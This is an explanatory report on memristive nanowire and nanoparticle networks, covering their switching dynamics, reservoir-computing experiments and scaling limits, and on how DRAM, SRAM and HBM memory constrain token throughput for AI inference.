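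*Intrinsic neuro-synaptic spiking dynamics and resonance in memristive networks* (Xu, Gottwald and Kuncic, 2026) uses a simple version of F with thresholds. Above 0.010 volts a filament grows, at a rate equal to the excess voltage. Below 0.005 volts it shrinks, and between the two thresholds it doesn't change. A junction conducts well once its filament has accumulated 0.010 volt-seconds of growth.

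Suppose these numbers apply to three junctions, A, B and C, in a row between two electrodes with 0.036 volts across them. Starting resistances vary widely in real networks, so let A start with twice the resistance of B or C. The same current flows through all three, so A takes half the voltage.

| Moment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage comes on | 0.018 V | 0.009 V | 0.009 V |
| A has partly switched | 0.010 V | 0.013 V | 0.013 V |
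| All three conduct fully | 0.012 V | 0.012 V | 0.012 V |

At first only A is above the threshold of 0.010 volts. Its filament grows by 0.008 volt-seconds every second, so A begins to conduct after about a second. As A's resistance falls, so does its share of the voltage, and at 0.010 volts its filament stops growing. The remaining 0.026 volts lie across B and C, which pushes both above the threshold, and they begin to conduct about three seconds later. Some of the voltage then returns to A, and all three filaments grow until they are complete.

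At 0.024 volts, however, the row never conducts. A starts at 0.012 volts and again settles at 0.010, which leaves only 0.007 volts each for B and C. In this model, a row of n junctions turns on only above n × 0.010 volts and, once on, turns off only below n × 0.005 volts. A row of three can therefore be either on or off between 0.015 and 0.030 volts, depending on its earlier state.

Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks*, found the same rule in a simulated network of 100 wires and 261 junctions. The shortest path between the electrodes had nine junctions, and the network turned on at 0.09 volts, when its conductance rose about a thousandfold. At a slightly higher voltage, the first junction on the path switched after 0.8 seconds and the last after about 6. Competing paths grew inwards from both electrodes, and the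 shortest formed first. Real networks follow the rule less exactly because their coatings vary in thickness, which makes the thresholds vary.

Xu and colleagues write the change in all the junction voltages as a sum of two parts:

dv/dt = −Ku + w

The list u contains each junction's voltage multiplied by the rate at which its conductance is changing. The matrix K describes how the wiring spreads the effect of those changes, and w is the effect of changes in the input. When the input is constant, w is zero, and all changes in voltage come from the junctions' changing conductance. In simulations with a constant 0.2 volts, these changes produced brief voltage peaks that resemble the spikes of neurons. Unlike a neuron, a junction can't repeat its peak until its conducting path has broken.

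### Short-term and long-term memory

Reweighting is the growth or decay of the filament at an existing junction, named by analogy with a synapse that becomes stronger or weaker. It gives the network a short-term memory. Two pulses in quick succession raise the conductance more than two spaced further apart, because the second arrives before the effect of the first has faded. Reweighting also changes the currents and voltages throughout the network, so paths that received no direct input can change as well.

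Rewiring changes the network's layout. A current of around a milliampere can heat a silver wire until it breaks and leaves a narrow gap. A new filament can later form across the gap, turning that piece of wire into another memristive junction. Caravelli and colleagues describe the change in layout as irreversible and a source of long-term memory, because it alters how every later current divides. Less drastic treatment can also have lasting effects. In networks of silver wires with titanium dioxide particles, a group in Japan used heat images to show that earlier current paths influence where later ones form.

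Neither kind of memory resembles the stored weights of today's neural networks. Inference needs fixed weights, which a filament that dissolves within seconds can't hold. Training needs to raise or lower particular weights by small amounts, but rewiring is permanent and the experimenter can't adjust each junction separately. Engineered resistive memory cells use similar filaments, but each cell has its own address. Short-term memory fades even faster in nanoparticle networks, and some researchers have begun adding memristive molecules to make it last.

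### A noisy network as a single junction

A network may contain millions of junctions, and nobody can measure them all while it runs. Kasdorf, Simpson-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework*, compare it to a black box for this reason. Milano and colleagues therefore modelled an entire silver nanowire network as if it were one junction with some randomness:

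dg = θ(g̃ − g)dt + σdW + Γdq

The first term pulls the state g towards a resting value g̃ at a rate θ. The second adds constant small noise of strength σ, and the third adds occasional jumps of size Γ. Without the jumps, this is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists first used to describe the velocity of a particle colliding with molecules in a fluid.

The resting value comes from a balance between growth and decay:

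dg/dt = κₚ(1 − g) − κ_d g

As the applied voltage increases, the growth rate κₚ rises exponentially and the decay rate κ_d falls exponentially. Growth and decay balance when g reaches its resting value, g̃ = κₚ/(κₚ + κ_d). After a change in voltage, the distance between g and its new resting value shrinks in proportion to e^(−θt), where the speed θ is κₚ + κ_d.

To find these rates, the team spent about a month applying 66 voltages from 0.1 to 6.6 volts, each for 10 hours, with an hour of rest in between. They waited more than five hours at each voltage before measuring the conductance, to be sure that the network had settled. The settled conductance followed an S-shaped curve as voltage increased, with its halfway point near 3.6 volts. A whole network can thus take far longer to respond than the seconds that a single filament lasts.

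At 3.6 volts the conductance jumped about once every 12 seconds. A jump ten times as big as another was about 600 times less likely. The model reproduces the size and timing of the noise and jumps, but the team had set the model's noise and jump terms from the same measurements, so the agreement is not an independent test. The model also leaves out permanent changes, such as rewiring, and cases in which a network has several stable states at one voltage.

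### Avalanches and the question of criticality

When a junction switches, it moves voltage to other junctions, which can make them switch too. Researchers call such a cascade an avalanche. If each switching event causes fewer than one other on average, avalanches die out quickly. If it causes more than one, they tend to spread through the whole network. At the critical point, where each event causes one other on average, avalanches of all sizes occur.

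To measure avalanches, Hochstetter and colleagues divide a recording into short time frames. An avalanche is an unbroken run of frames that contain switching events. Its size S is the number of events, and its duration T is the number of frames. Near a critical point, the probabilities P of different sizes and durations, and the average size ⟨S⟩ for each duration, should follow power laws:

P(S) ∝ S^(−τ)  P(T) ∝ T^(−α)  ⟨S⟩ ∝ T^γ

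The exponents should also satisfy γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1). This stricter test is useful because many processes unrelated to criticality also produce power laws. The early UCLA networks, for example, had a 1/f spectrum (the power of fluctuations was inversely proportional to their frequency), which some researchers took as a hint of criticality. Hochstetter and colleagues point out that unconnected memristors can collectively produce the same spectrum.

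*Avalanches and criticality in self-organized nanoscale networks* (Mallinson, Shirai and colleagues, 2019) gave the first strong evidence of criticality, from tin nanoparticles near the percolation threshold. Vahl and colleagues report that avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws, and that the exponents satisfied the relation expected at criticality. The average shape of the avalanches gave a consistent value for γ. Later experiments found similar behaviour in silver nanoparticles, even inside an oxide, and the power laws persisted when researchers sampled the signal every few microseconds.

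Hochstetter and colleagues found avalanches that pass the same test in silver nanowire networks near the voltage at which the networks turn on. But the network turned on abruptly, whereas critical points usually occur in gradual transitions. The exponents also differ between tin particles, polymer-coated silver wires and silver selenide wires. Vahl and colleagues suggest that these materials may belong to different classes of critical system, or that some may not be at a single critical point. A network is also not critical under all conditions. Milano and colleagues recorded jumps at 3.6 volts that came at independent, random times, without the correlations expected of critical avalanches.

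Criticality interests computer scientists because some neuroscientists think the brain processes information best near a critical point, where a signal can travel far without setting off the whole network at once. The idea is plausible, but the 2021 review calls it controversial among neuroscientists. The review also cites a test on a hardware network of spiking neurons, in which criticality improved performance only on complex tasks and could worsen it on simple ones.

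Hochstetter and colleagues likewise report that their nanowire networks handled the more complex tasks best at the "edge of chaos", the boundary between networks in which a small disturbance fades and those in which it grows. This boundary is different from the one for avalanches, so the result doesn't show that critical avalanches improve computation. The avalanche measurements alone can't show this either, because they describe how a network switches rather than how well it performs a task.

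### Self-assembly in chip manufacture

Vahl and colleagues note that methods for depositing nanoparticles are compatible with standard chip production, so a manufacturer could in principle put a random network on the same chip as ordinary circuits. Chipmakers are mostly interested in self-assembly for making regular patterns that are finer or cleaner than lithography alone produces.

The main candidates are block copolymers, molecules made of two different polymer chains joined end to end. The two chains repel each other but can't separate. When a manufacturer heats a thin film of these molecules, they arrange themselves into alternating stripes or dots. The spacing is tens of nanometres or less and depends on the length of the chains. Without guidance, the stripes curve like a fingerprint. A coarser lithographic pattern underneath keeps them straight, and if it has one guide line for every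 four stripes, the film has four times as many lines as the printed pattern. The manufacturer then etches away one polymer and uses the other as a mask. The same process can smooth the rough edges of lines printed by lithography.

DNA can also serve as a template. Strands with the right sequences fold into planned shapes, often about 100 nanometres across, with sites that hold particles or carbon nanotubes in chosen positions. DNA gives more control over individual parts than block copolymers do, but covering a whole wafer with correctly placed shapes is much harder.

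Defects are a bigger problem for block copolymers and DNA templates than for random networks, because a misplaced line in a processor can break a circuit, while a random network can route current around a misplaced wire. Research centres and chipmakers have tested block copolymers on full-size wafers for more than a decade, but by the mid-2020s the method had not become a standard step in volume production, and DNA templates were still a laboratory technique. If either method reaches volume production, it would probably first be used to make denser versions of conventional memory and processors.

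## What self-assembled networks can compute and what limits them

Researchers can't set a self-assembled network's junctions individually, so they usually take its behaviour as given and train a small program to interpret its response. Most tasks self-assembled networks have performed so far used this approach, called reservoir computing.

### Reservoir computing

A reservoir is a complex system that turns a simple input into many different signals. It can be a simulated neural network with random, fixed weights, or it can be a physical object. With a nanowire network the method works like this:

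1. The experimenter converts the input into a voltage u(t) and applies it to one or more electrodes.
2. Other electrodes pick up the response. Their voltages or currents at time t form a list of readings, r(t).
3. A computer multiplies the readings by a matrix of output weights, W. The result, W·r(t), is the answer.

Training changes only W. Because the output is a weighted sum of the readings, a single formula gives the best weights, and no error has to travel backwards through the network. Let R be a table with one column of readings for each moment in the training data, and let Y hold the correct answers. Then

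W = Y Rᵀ (R Rᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where Rᵀ is R with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there is one reading, with values 1, 2 and 3, and the correct answers are 2, 4 and 6. The formula gives W = 28/(14 + λ). With λ = 0 the weight is exactly 2, and with λ = 1 it is 1.87. The small misfit is worth accepting when the readings are noisy, because large weights magnify noise.

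According to Caravelli and colleagues, a physical reservoir needs three properties. It must have high dimensionality, meaning it gives many different readings. It must also be nonlinear. For example, suppose the answer should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the inputs gives the right answer in all four cases. But if one reading equals the product of the inputs, then "first input + second input − 2 × product" gives the right answer every time.

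The third property is fading memory, which means the response must depend on recent inputs but not on distant ones. Without memory, a reservoir couldn't relate a sound to the one before it, and if it never forgot, its response to a word would depend on what it had received hours earlier. *Fabrication of Stochastic Ni@PVP Nanowire Networks for Memristive Platforms* (2026) adds separation, meaning that different inputs must produce distinguishable responses.

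### Handwritten digits on a physical network

Zhu, Lilak and colleagues (2023), in *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, tested a physical network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The network consisted of silver selenide wires on a grid of 16 electrodes. They turned each image's 784 pixels into a series of voltages between 0.1 and 1 volt, each lasting a millisecond. They applied the series to one electrode, grounded another, and measured the response at five more.

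An image therefore took 0.784 seconds and produced 3,920 readings. A computer multiplied these by 39,200 output weights to get a score for each of the ten digits. The team trained the weights in two ways. The batch method went through 50,000 training images 100 times and adjusted the weights by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the error. The online method went through them once and updated the weights after every image:

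W(new) = W(old) + e bᵀ

Here e is the error on the latest image. The list b depends on the readings for that image and for all earlier images, so the weights that earlier images have left uncertain change most.

| Electrodes read | Online training | Batch training |
|---|---|---|
| One | 91.6% | 86.6% |
| Five | 93.4% | 91.4% |

It is unclear how much the network itself contributes to these accuracies, which were measured on 10,000 other images. Both columns use the same network, so the gap between them comes from the training method. The online method lost most of its advantage when the team left out a correction step for large errors. A linear classifier on the raw pixels typically scores about 92% on MNIST with only 7,840 weights. The nanowires thus seem to add a percentage point or two, but they need an output layer five times as large. Ordinary neural networks passed 99% on MNIST in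 the 1990s.

The improvement from using five electrodes instead of one is better evidence that the network does something useful. If the network only passed on weighted sums of the pixels, the four extra sets of readings would give a well-trained linear classifier no new information.

Zhu and colleagues compare their result with the 90.4% reported in a 2022 study by Gianluca Milano's group in Turin. That group simulated the nanowire network but used an array of resistive memory cells for the output layer. The study therefore didn't test a physical reservoir, though it suggests that the output layer needn't run on a digital processor. Simulated nanowire networks have reached about 98%, but with help from conventional methods. In one case, a convolutional filter, which picks out local patterns, processed the images first. In another, the researchers stacked several networks in a deep architecture.

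Physical networks have also classified spoken digits, speakers and Braille characters, and predicted time series. Caravelli and colleagues note that these experiments often used different operating conditions and ways of reading the network, which makes it hard to rank the devices.

### Recalling a digit from a sequence

The same device also performed a memory task. Zhu and colleagues fed it eight handwritten digits in the fixed order 1, 4, 7, 5, 1, 4, 7, 9, with new handwriting each time. A computer then tried to redraw one of the digits from the network's conductance during the digits that followed. The team varied the number of later digits the computer used from one to seven. On average, the drawings improved up to four later digits, then stopped improving.

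Some of the apparent recall was deduction from context, because the order never changed and later digits helped to identify the missing one. The digits 1, 4 and 7 follow both the 5 and the 9. The computer drew the 9 much better when it could also use the digit after those three, which shows whether the missing digit was a 5 or a 9.

To check for real memory, the team replaced some conductance readings with voltage readings, which respond almost instantly and retain little of the past. The drawings got worse, so the network did keep a trace of earlier digits, but the experiment doesn't show that it could recall an arbitrary eight-digit number.

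### Predicting a chaotic series in simulation

Simulations allow researchers to read every wire, which no physical device permits. Rajesh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Chaotic Time Series Prediction using Physical Neuromorphic Networks*, simulated a network of 500 wires and 9,905 junctions. Its task was to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a common test for reservoirs:

y(n+1) = 0.9 y(n) + 0.2 y(n−τ) / (1 + y(n−τ)¹⁰)

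Each value in the series depends on the previous one and on one from τ steps earlier. At about τ = 18 the series becomes chaotic, so two nearly identical starting points eventually lead to quite different values. At τ = 21 its behaviour is more complex.

During training, the network received the true series, and its output layer learned to predict the change from each value to the next. The team then stopped supplying the true values and used each prediction as the next input. This is much harder than predicting one step at a time, because every error affects all later predictions.

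They compared two ways of reading the network. One took a single voltage from each available wire at every step. The other, called time-multiplexing, took 20 readings from each wire within each step. In a typical run at τ = 18, the team read 452 wires with time-multiplexing.

| Accuracy over 100 steps | τ = 18 | τ = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| With time-multiplexing | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Without | 81.5% | 76.2% |

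The accuracy is 100% minus the typical (root-mean-square) error, expressed as a percentage of the series' range. This measure is generous, since constantly guessing the middle of the range scores 71% if the series spends equal time at every value. The result of 76.2% is therefore modest, but the multiplexed results show that the network followed the series fairly closely. Over 500 steps the predictions drifted from the true values, as expected for a chaotic series, but roughly kept the series' shape and main frequencies.

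### Tuning the network instead of the output

*Nanoparticle Networks for Neuromorphic Computing* (Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer, 2026) studied a design without a trained output layer. It simulated square grids of 9 to 225 metal particles, linked by organic molecules and surrounded by eight electrodes. One electrode supplies the input and another measures the output current. Constant voltages on the other six change how the network responds, so the experimenter would search for a set of voltages that gives the desired function.

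Unlike in the filament networks described earlier, single electrons tunnel from particle to particle, and each particle's charge makes it harder for another electron to arrive. The team applied a regular wave to the input, tried 1,000 combinations of control voltages, and measured how many distinguishable output waves each grid could produce. They didn't test the grids on any computing task.

Larger grids could produce a greater variety of waves, but only up to a point. The silicon beneath the particles weakens the influence of an electrode with distance. The distance over which the influence fades, in particles, is about

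Λ = √(C / C₀)

where C is the capacitance between neighbouring particles and C₀ the capacitance between a particle and the silicon. For the two silicon-coupled designs in the study, Λ is about 3 and 6 particles. Once a grid is much larger than this, the control voltages hardly reach its middle, and additional particles stop increasing the variety. A thicker insulating layer extends the electrodes' reach. In the limit of no coupling to the silicon, the simulations showed no ceiling.

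But that isolation removes a form of lasting memory. In grids much larger than Λ, charges become trapped in the middle and remain after the input stops, whereas in a fully isolated grid they always escape. The frequency at which the network best combines memory and nonlinearity also falls with size, in proportion to L^(−2.3), where L is the number of particles along one side. A grid ten times as wide would therefore have to run about 200 times more slowly.

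Temperature is another obstacle, because the simulations assume 0.1 kelvin, just above absolute zero. At 256 kelvin (−17 °C), heat alone moves the electrons past the barriers, so the grid behaves like a set of ordinary resistors and lacks the nonlinearity that a reservoir needs. The team estimates that this design must stay below roughly 14 to 30 kelvin. Filament networks don't have this restriction.

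In the simulations, the variety of responses increased when a random third of the junctions had four times the usual resistance, wherever those junctions were. This is encouraging for self-assembly, because a perfectly regular grid gives the same response to many different combinations of voltages, and disorder removes some of this duplication.

### Learning inside the network

In associative learning, the network itself changes. The experimenter applies an input, compares the response with the desired one, and either applies corrective voltages or changes which electrodes are used. Repeated currents strengthen some conducting paths while others decay, until the input tends to produce the right response. Caravelli and colleagues compare the process to evolution, in which changes that reduce the error survive.

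There is some physical evidence that such changes persist. Milano, Cultrera and colleagues (2023), in *Tomography of memory engrams in self-organizing nanowire connectomes*, mapped the inside of nanowire networks and found lasting traces of stimulation. They call these traces "engrams", the neuroscientists' word for the physical trace of a memory in the brain.

In 2023, Alon Loeffler and colleagues applied feedback to the n-back test, a working-memory task in which a person watches a series of items and decides whether each matches the one n places earlier. According to Caravelli and colleagues, positive and negative feedback converted the network's short-term memory of such a series into long-term memory. The feedback made use of earlier changes in the network, which influence its response to later ones.

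Associative learning would remove the need for a trained output layer, but it conflicts with reservoir computing because it requires the network to keep some effects of old inputs, which a reservoir has to forget. Corrections also affect other paths, so teaching the network a new association could weaken an old one. Caravelli and colleagues list the number of states a network can learn or store as an open question.

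### The gap in scale

Rajesh and colleagues took 20 readings from each of 452 wires and trained one output weight per reading, 9,040 in total. Zhu and colleagues trained 39,200 weights. A large language model can have about 10¹² weights, roughly 110 million times as many as in the first study and 25 million times as many as in the second. In both studies, the trained weights were in a conventional computer, not in the nanowires.

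The main difficulty is that training can't shape the junctions as it shapes every layer of a language model. In a reservoir, the material determines how the input changes, and training adjusts only how the readings are combined. Making enough junctions is a smaller problem, because at the density of a billion per square centimetre given earlier, 10¹² would fit on a tenth of a square metre.

The training formula also needs much more memory and computation as the number of readings grows, because the matrix R Rᵀ has a row and a column for every reading. With 9,040 readings it has about 82 million entries, and with a million it would have 10¹². Gradient descent doesn't need this matrix, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiment it took 100 passes through the data and reached a lower accuracy than the formula.

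Speed is also a limit, because every training example has to go through the physical network at least once. Reading in Zhu and colleagues' 50,000 images takes about 11 hours. Even at a millisecond per token, the 10 trillion tokens in the earlier training example would take more than 300 years on one network. At a microsecond per token, which is closer to the timescale of nanoparticle switching, they would take about four months. Many networks could divide the work, but their results would be hard to combine because no two networks respond alike.

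### Electrodes, memory and variation

Zhu and colleagues' networks contain thousands of wires, but their device had only 16 electrodes. That may be enough for some tasks. Caravelli and colleagues cite simulations in which reading a limited number of electrodes worked nearly as well as reading every wire, though they say more complex tasks still need testing.

The Mackey-Glass results depend much more on taking many readings. Rajesh and colleagues suggest that physical networks with millions of wires might perform well without time-multiplexing because their signals would be more varied. But in the version without multiplexing, they read every wire that didn't receive the input. A larger physical network provides more usable signals only if they can be measured, which requires more electrodes and more wiring to the rest of the chip. The team notes that the results still need confirmation in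 hardware.

Fading memory limits the length of input that a network can handle. In Rajesh and colleagues' simulation, the raised conductance disappeared about 0.4 seconds after the input stopped. At a millisecond per token, a typical AI agent's prompt of 68,000 tokens would take 68 seconds to enter, which is longer than most filaments in a silver network last. To access any part of its prompt, as a language model can through its KV cache, a reservoir would need a similar store outside the network.

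Researchers disagree about how the memory fades. Milano, Michieletti and colleagues (2026) model a network as a single noisy junction and, in a reply to a published comment, defend their assumption that its conductance decays exponentially. An exponential decay has one characteristic time, and after ten times that long only 0.005% of the change remains. The critics argue for a power law, which has no characteristic time and leaves a long tail of weak memory. Milano and colleagues reply that their model is a deliberate simplification for simulating circuits. The form of the decay matters for reservoir computing because it determines how much old inputs interfere with the processing of new ones.

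Output weights trained on one nanowire network won't suit another, because each has its own wiring and thresholds. Ordinary chips don't have this problem, so a company can train a language model once and copy its weights to thousands of them. Across ten random networks, the accuracy of Rajesh and colleagues' predictions at τ = 18 had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points with multiplexing and 6 without. A physical network also changes as its wires break and reconnect. Online training could help by updating the output weights as this happens, but every device would then need its own continuing supply of correct answers.

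Caravelli and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how much energy a self-assembled network would save on real tasks. A fair measurement would have to include the energy used by the circuits that apply the voltages, convert the readings into digital numbers and calculate the output. With Zhu and colleagues' device, the output layer alone does five times as much arithmetic as a linear classifier on the raw pixels. Unless the network replaces a larger calculation elsewhere, it increases total energy use.

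These limits matter less for small devices that process signals where they are produced. In a 2025 perspective, Caravelli and colleagues propose using these networks in sensors, robots and personal health care, where signals already change over time and power is scarce. A network that adapts to one patient's heartbeat doesn't need to match another network or remember a long document. Zhu and colleagues mention language processing as a future possibility but haven't tested it.

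### Could they become standard inference hardware?

In a LessWrong post that draws on research up to 2022, Rager and Webster make the more ambitious claim that nanowire networks could become the standard hardware for inference, and argue that AI safety researchers should prepare for this. The networks would be cheap to make, because manufacturers could deposit a drop of liquid containing the wires instead of laying out a chip precisely, and many different arrangements of the wires can work. Processing signals where the memory is could also make the networks faster and more efficient than GPUs.

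They propose training the network by having an external computer find suitable control signals for the physical system. The network would then carry out inference alone. They acknowledge that nobody can yet control the changes in a nanowire network well enough, and they call this the main bottleneck.

Rager and Webster wrongly state, as part of their argument about cost, that GPUs must be built as crossbar arrays. A crossbar array is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing, and it can multiply a matrix by a vector through the currents in the grid. GPUs instead multiply and add numbers in digital circuits made of transistors, and fetch those numbers from separate memory. The memory cells sit in rows and columns, but they only store the numbers. Their argument about cost requires only that GPUs need clean rooms and precise lithography, which is correct.

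But the wires are only one part of a working device. Zhu and colleagues used lithography to make the electrodes, and laboratory instruments to supply the voltages and measure the response. A product would need circuits to do the work of those instruments, probably on an ordinary chip. The relevant cost for inference is the cost per useful calculation, and no experiment described here provides that figure.

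The case for the speed and efficiency of self-assembled networks relies largely on evidence from other hardware. Rager and Webster note that an ideal in-memory processor can multiply a matrix by a vector in the same time regardless of the matrix's size. This applies to an array in which engineers have set each weight. A random network also transforms its input in one step, but nobody has chosen the transformation. Rager and Webster's evidence on pulse-based computing also comes from chips that engineers designed.

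They also compare energy use directly by dividing the energy of one 10-millisecond pulse by the number of junctions in a nanowire network, but they warn that the result isn't fully comparable with the figures for a GPU or the brain. A more basic problem is that a junction can carry current without doing useful work. Carlsmith's count of the V100's transistors went wrong for a similar reason.

Rager and Webster's concern about interpretability has better support. A researcher can inspect every weight and intermediate result of a neural network running on a GPU. Zhu and colleagues say they can't analyse a physical nanowire network element by element, because the electrodes provide too few readings. The output weights remain visible, but they show only how the computer uses the readings, not how the network produced them. If such a network ever did a large share of an AI system's work, researchers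 could examine little of that work with present interpretability methods. Rager and Webster think research into the networks' physics could help.

They also worry that cheap production, perhaps with kits for hobbyists, would make AI development harder for governments to monitor. A network made without a clean room would escape controls that rely on tracking advanced chips. But trained networks are hard to copy, which would help limit the spread of dangerous systems. Someone who obtained the output weights of such a system would also need the particular network they belong to, or would have to train a new one with conventional computers.

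## The memory that feeds today's AI processors

Today's AI processors store model weights in SRAM on the processor and in DRAM in the HBM stacks beside it. Both kinds of memory cell were invented in the 1960s. Neither shrinks much any more, and chipmakers now get most of their extra bandwidth from packaging.

### How a DRAM cell stores a bit

A DRAM cell consists of a transistor and a capacitor, a component that holds electric charge. A charged capacitor represents 1 and an empty one represents 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and the bit line, a wire that hundreds of cells share.

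To read a cell, the chip sets the bit line to half the full voltage V and switches the transistor on. Charge flows between the capacitor and the line, which changes the line's voltage by

ΔV = (V/2) × C / (C + C_line)

where C and C_line are the capacitances of the cell and the line. With a full voltage of 1 volt, 10 femtofarads for the cell and 30 for the line, the change is 0.125 volts, upwards for a 1 and downwards for a 0. An amplifier detects the direction and pushes the line to the full voltage or to zero. This also restores the cell, whose charge the reading has disturbed.

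A full cell with these values holds about 62,000 more electrons than an empty one, and they slowly leak away. The chip therefore has to refresh each cell every few tens of milliseconds, and more often when the chip is hot.

The capacitor is the main obstacle to smaller cells, because it must hold enough charge to produce a signal the amplifier can distinguish from noise. Manufacturers have made up for the smaller footprint by building capacitors as cylinders dozens of times taller than they are wide, which are hard to etch and can lean over or collapse. A thinner insulator would let the capacitor hold more charge but would also leak more. Memory makers sold 8-gigabit dies (single pieces of silicon) around 2014 and 32-gigabit dies about ten years later, whereas a fourfold increase took about three years in the 1980s and 1990s.

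### How an SRAM cell stores a bit

An SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters connected in a ring. An inverter outputs the opposite of its input, so if the first outputs 1, the second outputs 0, which keeps the first at 1. The ring holds its state without refreshing for as long as the power is on. The other two transistors connect the ring to the wires for reading and writing. Reading is fast because the cell drives the wires itself, but each cell takes up at least ten times the area of a DRAM cell.

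The inverters must match closely. In very small transistors, random differences of a few atoms change the voltage at which each one switches, and a cell with badly matched inverters can flip when the chip reads it. Designers therefore can't simply use the smallest transistors available. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's processors, the densest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in both the 5-nanometre process of 2020 and the main version of the 3-nanometre process that followed.

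At that size, the cells for a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights would cover 168 square centimetres, or about 20 of the largest chips that lithography can print in one piece. A few companies build processors around SRAM, but most use it only for data needed at the moment and keep the weights in DRAM.

### How high-bandwidth memory works

HBM uses ordinary DRAM cells but connects them to the processor with far more wires. Each stack has a base die that communicates with the processor and, above it, up to 16 DRAM dies, each ground down to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry signals and power through the dies. The stack and the processor usually sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board.

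A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. According to Business Wire, the HBM4 standard specifies 2,048 connections at up to 8 gigabits per second each, which comes to about 2 terabytes per second. An ordinary DDR5 memory module has 64 data connections and, at 6.4 gigabits per second each, delivers about 51 gigabytes per second. HBM4 also divides the stack into 32 independent channels, twice as many as HBM3, so the processor can fetch data from more places at once.

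| Generation | First products | Data connections | Gigabits per second, each | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2015 | 1,024 | 1 | 128 GB/s | 1 GB |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2 | 256 GB/s | up to 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 GB/s | up to 16 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s | up to 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,024 | 9.2–9.8 | 1.2 TB/s | up to 36 GB |
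| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 to over 11 | 2 to over 2.8 TB/s | 36 GB |

All three large memory makers shipped HBM4 in 2026. Micron began volume shipments in the first quarter with a 12-layer stack that runs at over 2.8 terabytes per second, according to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026). Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*, reports that SK Hynix began mass-production shipments to NVIDIA at the end of June. Samsung gives a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second, according to TechRadar's *Samsung ships HBM4 memory at 11.7Gbps speeds and claims early industry lead*. That figure requires each connection to run at 13 gigabits per second, and at the steady speed of 11.7 gigabits per second the bandwidth is 3.0 terabytes per second.

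*엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that each Rubin chip has eight HBM4 stacks. NVIDIA currently gives the chip's total memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, or 2.4 per stack, which is less than Micron and Samsung claim for their products. That total is still well above the 13 terabytes per second NVIDIA originally planned for Rubin, according to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026).

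Capacity has recently grown more slowly than bandwidth. A 12-layer HBM4 stack is about twice as fast as a 12-layer HBM3E stack but holds the same 36 GB. The HBM4 standard allows 64 GB, using 16 layers of 32-gigabit dies, and Micron has sent customers samples of a 16-layer stack with 48 GB.

Rubin has enough bandwidth to read its whole memory about 67 times per second. If a model fills that memory and uses every weight for every token, no user can get more than 67 tokens per second. Spreading a larger model over more chips doesn't change this, because capacity and bandwidth grow together. A user gets more speed only if the weights take up less of each chip's memory or the model uses only some of them for each token.

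### Producing one token with Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral, skips most of its weights. Mistral lists 1.05 trillion in total, of which 49 billion are active for each token. At one byte each, the active weights come to 49 GB. Suppose that the hardware has a total bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is roughly one data-centre GPU of the generation before Rubin. (One such GPU couldn't hold all the weights, so imagine the same totals spread over several slower chips.)

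Memory limit: 8 × 10¹² / (49 × 10⁹) = 163 tokens per second

Arithmetic limit: 10¹⁶ / (2 × 49 × 10⁹) = about 102,000 tokens per second

For one user, the arithmetic units could work 625 times faster than the memory allows. The memory limit is slightly too high, because *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives 52 billion active weights when the layers that convert text to numbers and back are included. If the chip had to read all of those weights, the limit would be 154.

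Storing the weights in fewer bits raises this limit. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, the 4-bit version takes up about 610 GB, an average of 4.6 bits per weight. If the active weights have the same average, the limit rises to about 280 tokens per second.

### Serving many users at once

Batching would easily close the gap for a dense model of 49 billion weights, which uses every weight for each token. With 625 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights, and each user would still get 163 tokens per second.

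Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which makes batching less effective. Its layers contain 128 blocks of weights called experts, and a small network called a router selects four of them for each token. Another expert and the rest of the model process every token. The router usually selects different experts for different users' tokens, so a larger batch requires reading more weights.

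Mistral's totals imply that about 1,033 billion weights belong to the experts that the router selects from, and about 17 billion are always active. If the router picked experts at random, a batch of B tokens would require

17 + 1,033 × (1 − (31/32)^B) GB

because each token leaves out any given expert with a probability of 124/128, or 31/32.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts used per layer | Data read | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
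|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 49 GB | 163 | 163 |
| 10 | 35 | 298 GB | 27 | 269 |
| 100 | 123 | 1,007 GB | 8 | 795 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 1,050 GB | 7.6 | 7,600 |

With ten users, total output rises by only 65%, while each user's speed falls to a sixth. Batching reaches its full benefit only once nearly all experts are in use. The arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory at about 13,400 users, compared with 625 for the dense model.

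Real routers don't choose experts at random. If many tokens go to the same expert, other chips must wait for the chip that stores it. Tokens must also travel between chips to reach their experts, which adds delays that the table leaves out.

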